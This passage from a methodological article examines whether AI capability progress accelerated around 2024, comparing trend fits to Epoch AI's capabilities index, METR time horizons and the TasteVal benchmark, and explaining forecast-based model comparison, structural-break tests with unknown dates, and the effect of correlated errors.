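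Later scores support the steeper slope. The broken line predicts a score of 162.9 for 9 June 2026, and the single line predicts 156.9. Claude Fable 5, released that day, scored 162.5 in Epoch AI's September data. Refitting the index can move a score by about a point, much less than the six-point gap between the forecasts. This check provides little evidence about whether the change was sudden, because the December analysis didn't include a smoothly accelerating curve. Epoch AI added that comparison later.

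### A date or a type of model

Epoch AI also describes the same acceleration with two separate lines, one fitted to 13 record-setting reasoning models and the other to 10 record-setting non-reasoning models, using scores from 1 September 2026. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the non-reasoning line by 6.

The two lines also differ in level. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the other. This gap equals almost nine months of progress at the slower line's pace. A jump like this would distort the slope or the date of a fitted break, as it could in METR's series.

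The two descriptions imply different things about the future. A break in time means that something sped up frontier progress in general, whatever type of AI model sets the next record. In a split by type, the fast rate belongs to reasoning models, and another new method could start a third line with its own level and slope. Extending the fitted lines to 1 January 2027 gives:

| Type of AI model | Break in time | Split by type |
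|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 172 | 170 |
| Non-reasoning | 172 | 147 |

Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for the next reasoning record on that date runs from 166 to 176, so a reasoning model's score can't distinguish between the two. A frontier non-reasoning model's score could, but there may never be another such model. Epoch AI counts every AI model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so its classification rules out the comparison after February 2025.

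The older non-reasoning models are more informative. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus scored only 126.5 almost a year later. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 a year after that. A straight line with a slope of 6 points a year averages a year of almost no progress with a year of fast progress. A line fitted to the nine non-reasoning records from Claude 3 Opus onwards has a slope of 10.8 points a year.

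Most of the acceleration also appears in AI models without reasoning training, and it began before o1 was released in September 2024. Between February and June 2024, the non-reasoning frontier was rising at about 11 points a year. Companies may have trained some of the later non-reasoning models on the output of reasoning models, but that can't explain the gains before o1's release. A general speed-up in early 2024 followed by an extra jump when reasoning models arrived fits the scores better than either change alone. This explanation is weakest in its reliance on GPT-4's score, which determines whether there was a year of slow progress.

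### Whether every point is the same size

All these slopes measure the rate of progress only if an ECI point represents the same amount of progress at 110 as at 150. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear and says that, in theory, a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on it and a change in slope means faster or slower progress.

An August 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum disputes this. Its author argues that nobody has a scale of AI capability with equal intervals. If one student gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but the marks don't show by how much. Benchmark scores have the same problem, and the author thinks combining many of them doesn't remove it.

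A simple transformation shows how the choice of scale can produce a break. Suppose that ability on scale A rises by 8 points every year. Scale B is the same up to 120 but counts every further point twice:

B = A, if A ≤ 120

B = 120 + 2(A − 120), if A > 120

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale A | 100 | 108 | 116 | 124 | 132 | 140 |
| Scale B | 100 | 108 | 116 | 128 | 144 | 160 |

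Both scales rank the AI models identically. On A progress is constant, while on B it doubles from 8 to 16 points a year halfway through the third year. More generally, if B = g(A), the chain rule gives

dB/dt = g′(A) · dA/dt

so a steeper stretch of g looks exactly like faster progress. A smoothly curving g would produce a smooth acceleration instead.

The ECI formula gives a reason to prefer one scale over another only because it assumes a particular shape for the benchmark curves. For example, if a benchmark has a difficulty of 120 and a slope of 0.1 on scale A, AI models 12 points below and 12 points above that difficulty score 23% and 77%. On scale B, the stronger model is 24 points above the difficulty, which makes the benchmark's curve lopsided. The formula's curves are always symmetric, so scale A would fit better.

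That only works for benchmarks whose useful range includes the bend. For a benchmark entirely above 120, the curve has the same shape on both scales, with half the slope on B. If the benchmarks that span the bend actually have lopsided curves, the wrong scale will fit better.

According to the essay, there is no good reason to assume that chess puzzles, science questions and long coding tasks all follow the same curve. Without that assumption, the scores rank models but don't show how far apart they are. School testing has a similar problem when it joins tests for different ages into one scale. Children can seem to learn faster or slower as they get older, depending on how the tests are joined.

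### The change in benchmarks

The mix of benchmarks could also change the slope of the trend. According to the essay, many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, and most of them tested maths, coding and multi-step reasoning. Reasoning models do best at these skills. If the index increasingly measures them, models that specialise in them will seem to pull ahead faster.

An independent refit supports part of this. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, replaces the single capability score with four skills. The four-skill model predicts left-out scores much better than a single index, by about 1,000 points of log predictive density with a reported uncertainty of 33. One of the skills is answering older question-and-answer benchmarks. The eight benchmarks that define this skill most purely have no results from AI models released after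 mid-2024, so the mix of tests changed at about the same time as the slope.

The essay's author also found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. This fits a shift towards the skills of newer AI models but not the simple stretching in the example above, because stretching the top of the scale would make the newer benchmarks' slopes look shallower.

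Part of the bend might come from the penalty in the old fitting method, whose formula appears in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*. In the essay's fit without the penalty, the newer benchmarks were about twice as steep as the older ones, compared with 1.5 times as steep with it. Benchmark scores mostly determine the product of a benchmark's slope and the capability gap between AI models, so if the penalty makes the newer slopes a quarter too low relative to the older ones, the gaps between newer models come out a third too wide. That would be enough to turn a true ratio of 1.4 between the trend's slopes after and before the break into 1.85. This is an upper estimate, because the penalty also pulls capabilities together, which narrows the gaps.

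The same criticism applies to METR's task suite, which joins very short tasks to much longer ones. The essay's author noticed that progress on it speeds up once AI models have solved about a quarter of the tasks, which is roughly when they have finished the shortest ones. If both measures show faster progress because of how their makers joined easy tests to hard ones, their agreement about 2024 is weaker evidence of a real speedup than it seems.

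### Refits that would test the objection

A commenter on the essay asked what evidence would count against it, and suggested refitting the ECI with other link functions (the curves that turn capability into an expected score). If the acceleration disappeared under a reasonable alternative, the result would depend on an arbitrary choice of link function.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* ran part of this test. It replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and the two performed about equally well in cross-validation, but the paper doesn't give the slopes before and after April 2024 under the alternative. The essay's author expects the acceleration to survive the test but wouldn't be very reassured if it did, since every benchmark would still share one shape. If the acceleration disappeared, that would be much stronger evidence against it than its survival would be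 for it. A harder test would let the shape vary between benchmarks and measure how much variation it takes to remove the acceleration. If that required curves quite unlike the observed ones, the objection would be much weaker.

The commenter also suggested scoring each AI model only on benchmarks older than the model, so that benchmarks designed around reasoning models couldn't raise those models' scores. But old benchmarks saturate. Near a score of 95%, one more ECI point adds only about a fifth as much to the score as it does near 50%, so small errors in the score become large errors in estimated capability. The essay's author expects that refitting the index this way would weaken the acceleration only slightly.

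A third suggestion is to keep all the data but let each benchmark's slope differ between AI models released before the benchmark and those released after it. This would test directly whether benchmarks distinguish unusually well between the AI models of their own time, but it would add many parameters to a data set in which most scores are already missing.

Some existing checks don't answer the objection. The Rosetta Stone researchers dropped benchmarks at random 100 times and got a median overall slope of 0.54 units a year, almost the same as with the full set. But random removal leaves the change from older to newer benchmarks in place, and the check tested the average rate, not the break. The maths and software versions of the index don't answer it either, because Epoch AI scales them to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

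The researchers also compared benchmarks on which AI companies report results with other benchmarks. Measured capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Training for well-known tests therefore seems unlikely to explain much of the acceleration, although a shift in the skills that benchmarks cover still could.

Even a real shift towards reasoning might be harmless. The essay's author concedes that reasoning may matter more as tasks get harder, in which case newer benchmarks should give it more weight. The acceleration would then be genuine for the kinds of work the index covers, but it might not extend to all work. In its later curve comparison, Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify.

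Forecasting the index itself doesn't require equal intervals. The broken line came within half a point of Claude Fable 5's score, and it could have done so even if the scale alone had caused the bend. The fitted curves can also convert a future score into expected results on particular benchmarks. Equal intervals matter when someone concludes from the slopes that AI itself is improving 1.85 times as fast as before.

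## Epoch's comparison of eight curves by their predictions

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which dated the break to April 2024, compared only a single line with a broken line and scored both on the data used to fit them. In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight trend models to four measures of capability and ranked the models by how well they predicted later scores.

### Four measures and eight candidates

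Two of the measures are the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5, and the natural logarithm of METR's time horizon on the 1.1 suite. Epoch AI built the other two by applying an item response model to individual questions. The combined maths index uses results from MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, mock papers for the AIME competition and the MathArena leaderboard. The WeirdML V2 index covers one benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, in which an AI model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools.

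The candidates, from slowest to fastest implied growth, are:

| Candidate | Rate of progress |
|---|---|
| Single line | Constant |
| Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Constant within each type |
| Broken line | Constant, or changes once |
| Log-augmented line | Rises with the logarithm of time |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Rises as a power of time |
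| Exponential | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

For METR's measure, these curves describe the logarithm of the horizon, so the exponential candidate means that the horizon itself grows double-exponentially. The five smooth curves are constrained so that a rising curve can bend only upward, and none of the eight candidates is an S-curve, so only the broken line or the separate lines could have shown a slowdown.

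The broken-line candidate uses BIC at each refit to determine whether to include a break. Without a break, its forecasts are the same as the single line's. The ranking of the eight candidates depends on prediction error alone.

### The expanding window, one step at a time

Forecasting researchers call this kind of test rolling-origin evaluation. At each step the analyst can let the training data grow or keep them at a fixed length by dropping the oldest points. According to *The cost of ensembling* (2025), most practitioners prefer the growing version, especially for short series, because it uses the full history. But it also keeps points from before a change in the trend in every later fit.

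Epoch AI chose starting cutoffs that gave each curve at least four or five points: January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for the maths index and January 2025 for WeirdML V2. At each cutoff it fitted every candidate to the earlier data and calculated five errors, one for the next point alone and the others for all points within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. Each is a root mean square error (RMSE), a typical miss in the units of the measure:

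RMSE = √(Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / m)

where m is the number of scores in the test window. The training data then grew by one observation, and the process started again. A candidate's overall result is its average error across the cutoffs.

Epoch AI chose six months as its main forecasting distance before comparing the curves. This was a compromise, long enough to be a real forecast but short enough to test on a short record. An analyst who chose among the five distances after seeing the results could pick the one at which their preferred curve predicted best.

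An invented index, for example, has a new record every three months, starting at month 0: 120, 122, 123, 125, 130, 132, 135 and 138. The first cutoff comes after the fifth score, at month 12, so the window covering the next six months contains 132 and 135.

| | Single line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| RSS on the five training scores | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| Forecast for month 15 (actual score 132) | 130.9 | 134.4 |
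| Forecast for month 18 (actual score 135) | 133.2 | 140.2 |
| RMSE within six months | 1.5 | 4.0 |

The quadratic fits the training scores much better than the line, and its BIC is better by 4.2 even with the penalty for its extra parameter. But its curvature comes largely from the last training score, 130, which was unusually high, and it overshoots both later scores. At the next step, the score of 132 is added to the training data and the window covers 135 and 138. The refitted line has an RMSE of 1.4 and the refitted quadratic 2.6. Averaged over the two steps, the RMSE is 1.4 for the line and 3.3 for the quadratic.

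### Four ways to prepare the data

Choosing which AI models to plot can create a change in the rate of progress. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 led the ECI for a year, until February 2024. After that, the lead changed 17 times, and models held it for a median of about seven weeks.

More frequent releases can look like faster progress even if the underlying rate is constant. Suppose that companies' best technology improves by 10 points a year, and that each release matches the technology's level on that day. If releases come once a year, the best available AI model is on average six months, or 5 points, behind the technology. If they come every seven weeks, it is on average only 0.7 points behind. The best available score therefore gains an extra 4.3 points as releases go from yearly to every seven weeks.

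Luck also inflates record scores. The ECI's intervals for recent AI models correspond to a standard error of about 1.5 points. If two equally capable models have independent errors of that size, the higher score is on average 0.8 points too high. With ten such models, the highest score is on average 2.3 points too high. As more companies compete at the frontier, this effect alone can raise the records by a point or two.

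Epoch AI prepared each data set in four ways:

- **Record-setting releases** are the usual frontier series.
- **Named releases** include the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. This removes the selection for luck, but someone has to decide which releases count as main ones.
- **The daily maximum** gives every day the best score available by then, so the trend is a staircase.
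- **Daily interpolation** replaces each step with a straight line from one record to the next, which removes the effect of release frequency in the example above.

For the first two versions, it calculated errors per day as well as per release, so that months with many releases wouldn't dominate the average. This gives six rankings for each measure. The main conclusions held across all four versions.

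Daily interpolation is a problem in a forecasting test because the values between two records depend on the second record's score. If the training data stop between two releases, they already contain information about the next one, unless the analyst redoes the interpolation at each cutoff.

### Separate lines win on three measures

The separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on the ECI, the time horizon and the maths index. On these measures, reasoning models had a one-off jump in level and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. On WeirdML V2, a single line predicted best.

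Epoch AI gives two possible explanations for why WeirdML V2 is the exception. Companies may not have focused their reinforcement learning on tasks with five attempts and no tools, or statistical power may be low because WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

If the rate of progress on WeirdML V2 has been constant, it may have been fast all along. *WeirdML time horizons*, a LessWrong post by the benchmark's creator, converts WeirdML results into time horizons using language models' guesses of how long each task would take a human researcher. A single exponential fitted to ten record-setting AI models, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, has a doubling time of 4.8 months (95% interval 3.8 to 5.8). This is closer to METR's recent doubling time than to its original one of seven months. However, because the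 task times are guesses, they are weak evidence about the rate.

The three measures that agree are also not independent of each other, since the ECI includes maths benchmarks and all three lean towards programming and mathematics. Because of that lean, Epoch AI is cautious about extending the result to work that is harder to check. It also warns that "reasoning" covers several changes that came within a few months of each other: more computing power used for each answer, heavier use of reinforcement learning and the written-out reasoning itself. The success of the separate lines doesn't show which of these changes mattered.

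### Near-winners and the missing growth rate

To test how robust each result was, Epoch AI dropped one observation at a time and ranked the curves again. For the daily versions, it dropped blocks of 10% of the data, because removing a single day would change almost nothing. It counted any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials among the best-performing fits. With 20 or fewer observations, each deletion is at least 5% of the trials, so a curve had to beat the overall winner only once.

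This checks how stable the ranking is, and Epoch AI doesn't present it as a formal test. It can reveal a ranking that depends on one AI model, but every trial reuses nearly all of the same historical data, so an error shared by many scores, or a run of unusual years, would affect all the trials alike.

For each of the three measures that sped up, several other accelerating curves also performed well, so the comparison couldn't fix a precise growth rate. The candidates can disagree a lot about the present. The 18 ECI records from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, with Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, give these slopes for June 2026:

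| Trend model | Current slope (points a year) |
|---|---|
| Single line | 13.6 |
| Line for reasoning models only | 14.2 |
| Quadratic | 20.9 |

The separate lines fit these records much better than the quadratic does, with an RSS of 19 against 89. But the quadratic came closer to the next big score. It gives 173.5 for 9 November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, while the reasoning line gives 167.9. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the model scored 174.

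That is just inside the top of the reasoning line's 90% prediction interval, which runs from 164.5 to 174.1 three days later. Bogaart and colleagues call the score one data point, and the scale had also shifted slightly. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, level with the reasoning line in late September. By November, the model's score was 169. The new Bayesian scoring method accounts for about one point on average. If Fable 5.2's score includes a similar upward revision, as much as half of its six-point lead over the line could come from the scoring.

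### What hindsight contributed

Each fit in an expanding window uses only the scores available at its cutoff, but whoever chose the candidate curves could see the later scores too. Epoch AI included the split by model type in 2026, when reasoning models were already known to lead the field. A forecaster at the first ECI cutoff, in June 2024, had no reasoning models to fit and no reason to give them a separate line. The report doesn't explain how it scored the separate lines in windows before the first reasoning model appeared.

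The scores also contain some hindsight because, as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains, refitting the index to new results can shift old AI models' scores. A training set that ends in June 2024 therefore uses scores that weren't available then. The shifts are usually small and affect all eight curves, so this matters less than the choice of which curves to compare.

Starting the comparison later, once two reasoning models had set ECI records, gives a rough check on how much the split depends on hindsight. The next table shows six-month prediction errors, in ECI points, for three candidates fitted to the records from GPT-4 onwards, using Epoch AI's September 2026 scores.

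| Training data end on | Scores tested | Single line | Broken line | Separate lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2024 (o1) | 3 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| 31 March 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 3 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 7 August 2025 (GPT-5) | 4 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Average | | 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.3 |

The separate lines win all three rounds, so they don't win only in windows where using them would be unfair. They win because scores jumped when o1-preview and o1-mini arrived, and the broken line can only fit that jump as a steeper slope. By August 2025 the broken line's slope was 17.6 points a year, compared with 14.0 for the reasoning line, and its predictions were too high for every score in the next six months.

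Using the reasoning line to forecast in December 2024 would still have been risky. It was based on only two data points, and its slope of 23 points a year was far above its later value. The forecaster would also have had to assume that reasoning models would remain a separate class with their own trend, which is much easier to see now.

### Few independent tests

The test windows overlap, so the scores of o3 and o3-pro count in both of the first two rows of the table above. A new record comes about every seven weeks, so each score falls in three or four successive six-month windows. In the daily versions, each score affects well over a hundred windows. One surprising AI model can therefore make a curve look bad in many windows.

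Counting non-overlapping periods gives a better idea of how much evidence there is. Between the first cutoff and the April report, the time horizon had room for four such six-month periods, the ECI and the maths index for three each, and WeirdML V2 for two. That may be enough to reject a curve that fails badly, but it isn't enough to reliably rank curves with similar errors.

There is also little data from before the change. At the ECI's first cutoff, the frontier series had only one record from 2022 (GPT-3.5), one from 2023 (GPT-4) and a few from the first half of 2024. The maths and WeirdML V2 tests start during or after the arrival of reasoning models, so they mostly measure how quickly each curve adapts to a change already in the data, and hardly test whether it would have predicted one in advance.

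Six months is also too short to test a long forecast. A quadratic rises above its tangent by ch² after h years, where c is its curvature. For the ECI quadratic above, c is 2.5, so the curve is only 0.6 points above its tangent after six months, far less than the uncertainty in one score, but 250 points above it after ten years. Accurate six-month predictions are therefore good evidence about the current level and slope, but almost no evidence about whether the slope will keep rising.

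### When BIC and prediction error disagree

According to *Cross-sectional Markov model for trend analysis of observed discrete distributions* (2015), BIC is used to find the model that is most probable given the data, while time-series cross-validation tests how well a model extrapolates. A forecaster using cross-validation can choose a model by the same error that matters for the final forecast. However, cross-validation requires holding back some of the data, according to *Model combinations through revised base-rates* (2021), and this is a substantial loss when the whole record has only 18 points.

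Mathematically the two methods are fairly close relatives. BIC approximates −2 times the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, which is the probability that a trend model and its prior assign to the whole data set. The chain rule of probability turns this into a running total of forecasts:

ln p(y₁, …, yₙ) = Σ ln p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Each term scores a prediction of the next point from all the earlier ones, and the total includes every point from the first. The April test starts only once a curve has enough data to be usable, scores predictions six months ahead and doesn't account for how confident each prediction was. *A general framework for probabilistic model uncertainty* (2024) describes a related result, in which the marginal likelihood equals an average over every way of leaving points out.

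They can therefore disagree when a trend model describes the history well but extrapolates badly from its end. The ECI records up to GPT-5 in August 2025 are an example. BIC favours the broken line over the single line by about 20, because a single line fits 2023 and 2024 very poorly. Over the next six months, though, the single line had the smaller error, 1.8 points against 3.3. It was too low, but the broken line was too high by more. Someone asking whether progress had sped up would have been right to follow BIC, and would have got a worse forecast from the curve it chose. (Both methods prefer the separate lines to either.)

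They also differ in how often they include unnecessary parameters. *Model Selection in Time Series Analysis* (2018) gives a 15.7% chance that a criterion like AIC will include one particular useless variable. This is the large-sample probability that pure noise improves the fit by more than AIC's penalty of 2. For BIC, the same approximation gives 9% with 17 data points and 0.9% with 1,000.

Prediction error includes no fixed penalty for extra parameters, so a useless parameter counts against a curve only if it makes the forecasts worse in the windows available. With three or four separate periods, a curve with a false bend can easily predict well by chance. A low six-month error is a good reason to use a curve for the next six months, but it doesn't give the probability that a steady trend would have produced an apparent break of the size observed.

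## Testing for a break whose date is not known in advance

A significance test estimates how often a steady trend would produce, by chance, an apparent break as strong as the one in the data. The standard test for a break assumes the analyst chose the date before looking at the data, which analysts of AI trends rarely do. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used a version that allows for a search over dates and found a break in December 2025.

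### What TasteVal measures

TasteVal is a benchmark that uses eight open-ended machine-learning research tasks to measure how efficiently an AI model uses computing power for experiments. The model designs experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed AI agent writes the code and runs it on one GPU for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn gave the same tasks and agent to 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline.

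An AI model's compute multiplier is the GPU time the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needed. If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models but excluded three from the trend because they weren't at the frontier, so the break test uses 17. GPT-4 had a multiplier of 0.03, and Claude Opus 5.5 had one of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

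### The test, step by step

1. Fit a single line to the logarithm of the multiplier, and call its residual sum of squares RSS₀.
2. Take a release date that leaves at least three AI models on each side. Fit separate lines to the earlier and later models, and add their residual sums of squares to get RSS₂.
3. Compute the Chow F-statistic for that date:

F = [(RSS₀ − RSS₂)/q] / [RSS₂/(n − 2q)]

4. Repeat for every admissible date and keep the largest F, known as sup-F (short for supremum). Its date is the estimated break.
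5. Simulate 3,000 series with no break by resampling the single line's residuals. Run the whole search on each one and record its largest F.
6. The p-value is the share of simulated series whose largest F is at least as big as the real one.

Here n is the number of AI models and q = 2 is the number of coefficients in one line. The top of the fraction is the improvement in fit per extra coefficient, and the bottom is the remaining scatter. With 17 AI models, F = 6.5 × (RSS₀/RSS₂ − 1).

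Jaffe and Sherburn ran the test on the compute multiplier once against release date and once against the ECI. They also ran it on the performance multiplier, which compares the AI model's final score with the expert's, regardless of how much computing time either used.

| | Compute multiplier, by date | Compute multiplier, by ECI | Performance multiplier, by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated break | 11 December 2025 (GPT-5.2) | 153.5 (GPT-5.2) | 11 December 2025 |
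| Doubling before the break | 14.0 months | 15.7 points | |
| Doubling after the break | 3.0 months | 4.6 points | |
| R², one line | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| R², two lines | 0.96 | 0.95 | |
| sup-F | 26.5 | 14.5 | 7.2 |
| p-value | below 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.12 |

A sup-F of 26.5 means that splitting the line removed 80% of the residual sum of squares. At most two of the 3,000 simulated series had a sup-F that high. The performance multiplier's break wasn't significant, so Jaffe and Sherburn kept a single trend for it, with a doubling time of 14.6 months.

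### What the test against the ECI adds

The multiplier could show a break when plotted against release date just because general capability sped up and research skill followed it. Plotting the multiplier against the ECI instead takes the pace of general progress out of the comparison. If research skill had kept its old relationship to general capability, this plot would show no break.

Research skill also shows a break when plotted against the ECI, so each ECI point now brings more research skill than before. Based on the doubling times, research skill grows 4.7 times as fast per month after the break and 3.4 times as fast per ECI point. As a rough breakdown, a factor of 3.4 comes from the larger gain per ECI point, and the remaining factor of 1.4 comes from faster growth in the ECI itself.

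The second test doesn't independently confirm the first, because it uses the same 17 multipliers and the AI models come in much the same order on both axes. If a run of multipliers after GPT-5.2 were high by chance, both plots would show a break.

The compute multiplier may also have exaggerated the change. A run's score often rises quickly at first and then flattens out, so an AI model that does slightly better can pass the expert's final score many hours earlier. Between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, the performance multiplier rose by 13%, while the compute multiplier rose 2.7-fold. The compute multiplier is the right one for estimating how much computing time an AI model saves, but its rise doesn't mean that research quality improved as abruptly.

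### The price of searching

With 17 AI models and at least three on each side, there are up to 12 places to split the line. If the trend is steady, an ordinary F table gives a 5% chance that F exceeds 3.8 at a date fixed in advance. An analyst who tries 12 dates and reports the one with the largest F would get a false alarm 46% of the time if the tests were independent. Neighbouring splits divide the models almost identically, so the tests are correlated and the true rate is lower, but still well above 5%.

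For the performance multiplier, an F of 7.2 has a p-value of 0.008 if the break date was chosen in advance, and most analysts would report that as a clear break. When the date is not known in advance, the simulations give a p-value of 0.12, meaning that about one in eight steady series would produce an F at least that large.

According to *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018), Richard Quandt proposed in 1960 taking the maximum of the test statistic over all possible break dates, and Donald Andrews gave a general treatment of its distribution in 1993. Ordinary F tables do not apply, because the break date has no meaning when there is no break, and the maximum of many overlapping statistics has its own distribution. The acceleration detector in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which often gives false alarms, does not correct for this.

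Published critical values exist for long series, but Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, recommend always simulating them. They also advise taking the residuals from the fit without a break, as Jaffe and Sherburn did, because lines fitted to short end segments give imprecise residuals.

Boldea and Hall describe a slightly different simulation, the wild bootstrap. It leaves each residual at its own date and multiplies it by a random number, for example +1 or −1. This preserves any change in the size of the errors over time, which shuffling would lose. The method might suit capability data better, since the newest scores are often the noisiest.

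### Why a jump costs 6

Information criteria also have to penalize the search for a break date. AIC's penalty corrects for optimism, which is how much better a fitted model does on its own data than on new data from the same process. Each ordinary parameter adds 1 to this gap on average, measured in log-likelihood. AIC multiplies the log-likelihood by −2, so the penalty is 2 per parameter.

Nakajima and Ninomiya worked out the optimism for a breakpoint. Suppose the trend jumps at some true date, and let Q(τ) be the change in log-likelihood when the analyst moves the break from there to τ. Each point that this puts on the wrong side of the break lowers Q on average, but noise can make a wrong date look better than the true one. Q therefore behaves like a random walk that starts at zero at the true date and drifts downward in both directions. The fitted break is the date at which Q peaks.

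On new data the random steps are different, so the date of the old peak is just a wrong date. If Q* is the walk for the new data, the optimism from choosing the date is the average of

max Q(τ) − Q*(τ̂)

where τ̂ is the date at which Q peaked. For small jumps, both walks approach Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. The peak is then 1.5 above zero on average, and the same date loses an average of 1.5 on new data. The total is 3, which AIC doubles to 6.

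If the two segments must meet, moving the break a little hardly changes the fitted line. The log-likelihood then varies smoothly with the break date, so the breakpoint adds 2 to the AIC, like any other parameter.

In the ten-point example, the best pair of separate lines splits after the fourth score and has an RSS of 7.2. The two lines happen to cross at t = 3.8, between the fourth and fifth scores, so they are identical to the best joined broken line. Their AIC still depends on what the analyst allowed:

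| Trend model | AIC |
|---|---|
| Joined segments, breakpoint costs 2 | 6.7 |
| Quadratic | 9.2 |
| Separate lines, breakpoint costs 2 | 8.7 |
| Separate lines, breakpoint costs 6 | 12.7 |
| Single line | 29.0 |

With the corrected penalty, the single line is still not competitive, but the model with separate lines now ranks below the quadratic. Allowing a jump between the lines gives the analyst a larger set of curves to choose from, so the penalty for that flexibility applies even when the best fit has no jump.

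The penalty of 6 doesn't fully protect against false breaks. Its derivation assumes that a break exists, so it accounts for error in locating a real break but not for the chance of finding one in pure noise. Nakajima and Ninomiya also simulated series of 100 to 300 points with one true break between joined segments. AIC selected at least one extra break in 8–17% of runs, while BIC did so in fewer than 1%. But BIC was more likely to miss the real break. With 100 points and the smallest change, it selected no break in 84% of runs, compared with 43% for AIC.

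Boldea and Hall describe a modified BIC in which the penalty for a break is three times the penalty for a coefficient, the same ratio as 6 to 2. Both corrections can be applied to TasteVal because sup-F determines the ratio of RSS₀ to RSS₂. In the next table, a positive number means the criterion favours two separate lines over one.

| | AIC, break costs 2 | AIC, break costs 6 | BIC, ordinary charge | BIC, triple charge | Simulated p-value |
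|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier, by date | 21.6 | 17.6 | 19.1 | 13.5 | below 0.001 |
| Compute multiplier, by ECI | 13.9 | 9.9 | 11.4 | 5.8 | 0.003 |
| Performance multiplier, by date | 6.7 | 2.7 | 4.2 | −1.5 | 0.12 |

All the criteria favour a break in the compute multiplier. For the performance multiplier, the simulations indicate that the evidence for a break is too weak, and only BIC with the triple penalty gives the same result.

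### Correlated errors

When neighbouring errors are correlated, data from a steady trend can stay above the fitted line for several points and then below it for several more. Separate lines follow these runs closely, which makes the remaining scatter look small and F look large. *Generalised mixed effects models for changepoint analysis of biomedical time series data* (2024) reports that such correlation generally produces more false positives in methods that don't account for it. *Modelling Nonstationary Time Series using Trend-Stationary Hypothesis* (Abdikhadir, 2025) warns that AIC and BIC also tend to select too many breaks when errors are correlated.

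TasteVal's errors are probably correlated. All 17 AI models come from OpenAI or Anthropic, so many of them are closely related. Only one of the six models released before GPT-5.2 is Anthropic's, compared with six of the ten released after it. If Anthropic's models are unusually good at these eight tasks, their larger share of the later models could look like a change in the trend.

The AI models also share reference points. Comparison with experts doesn't measure very weak or very strong AI models well, so Jaffe and Sherburn compared each one with GPT-4, the experts or Claude Opus 5.0, whichever was closest in date, and then converted the results to one scale. An error in a conversion shifts the results for all the AI models that share that reference point. The reference point changes around the end of 2024 and again well into 2026, so neither change coincides with the break. The second change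 could still affect the slope of the later trend line, but the doubling time after the break barely moved when they compared every AI model directly with the experts.

Resampling residuals one at a time destroys their order, so the simulated series have independent errors even if the real errors are correlated, and the p-value then comes out too low. As a rough guide, a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring errors makes F about three times too large. Dividing by three leaves an F of about 9 for the test against date and 5 for the test against the ECI. With independent normal errors, a threshold of 8.6 keeps the false-alarm rate across 12 splits below 5%. With a correlation of 0.5, then, the break against date would be borderline and the one against the ECI would no longer be significant.

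One possible remedy is to resample blocks of neighbouring residuals, which keeps some of their order. Boldea and Hall expect this to work but say that nobody has proved that it does for these tests. Seventeen points give only about four separate blocks of four, which is too few to represent the range of series that chance could produce.

Estimating the correlation and correcting for it is no easier. Fang and Siegmund (2020), in *Detection and Estimation of Local Signals*, found that real breaks push estimates of the correlation upward, which sometimes seriously reduces the test's power to detect them. In the ten-point example, the correlation between neighbouring residuals is 0.47 around the single line and −0.47 around the two separate lines. The estimate used in the test therefore depends on whether the analyst assumes a break, which is what the test is meant to determine.

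Errors may even accumulate from one score to the next if each AI model builds on the last and keeps its gains. For this case, Casini and Perron describe tests that use the changes between successive scores. In the ten-point example, the average change rises from 3.75 in the first four steps to 8.0 in the last five. After allowing for the search over break dates, the p-value is at most 0.04. The ordinary test on the scores gives a p-value of at most 0.002, so the evidence for a break is much weaker if errors accumulate.

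Studies of these tests mostly use far longer series. *Bootstrapping Structural Change Tests* (2018) simulated series of 120 to 480 points. *Assessing Health Care Interventions via an Interrupted Time Series Model* (2018) simulated 10,000 series without a break for each scenario, and found false positives hardest to control when the series was short and the correlation high. It recommends at least 120 time points for highly correlated data. No AI capability trend has close to 120 points, so a p-value of 0.003 from 17 AI models is less reliable than it looks.

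### Few models and one break

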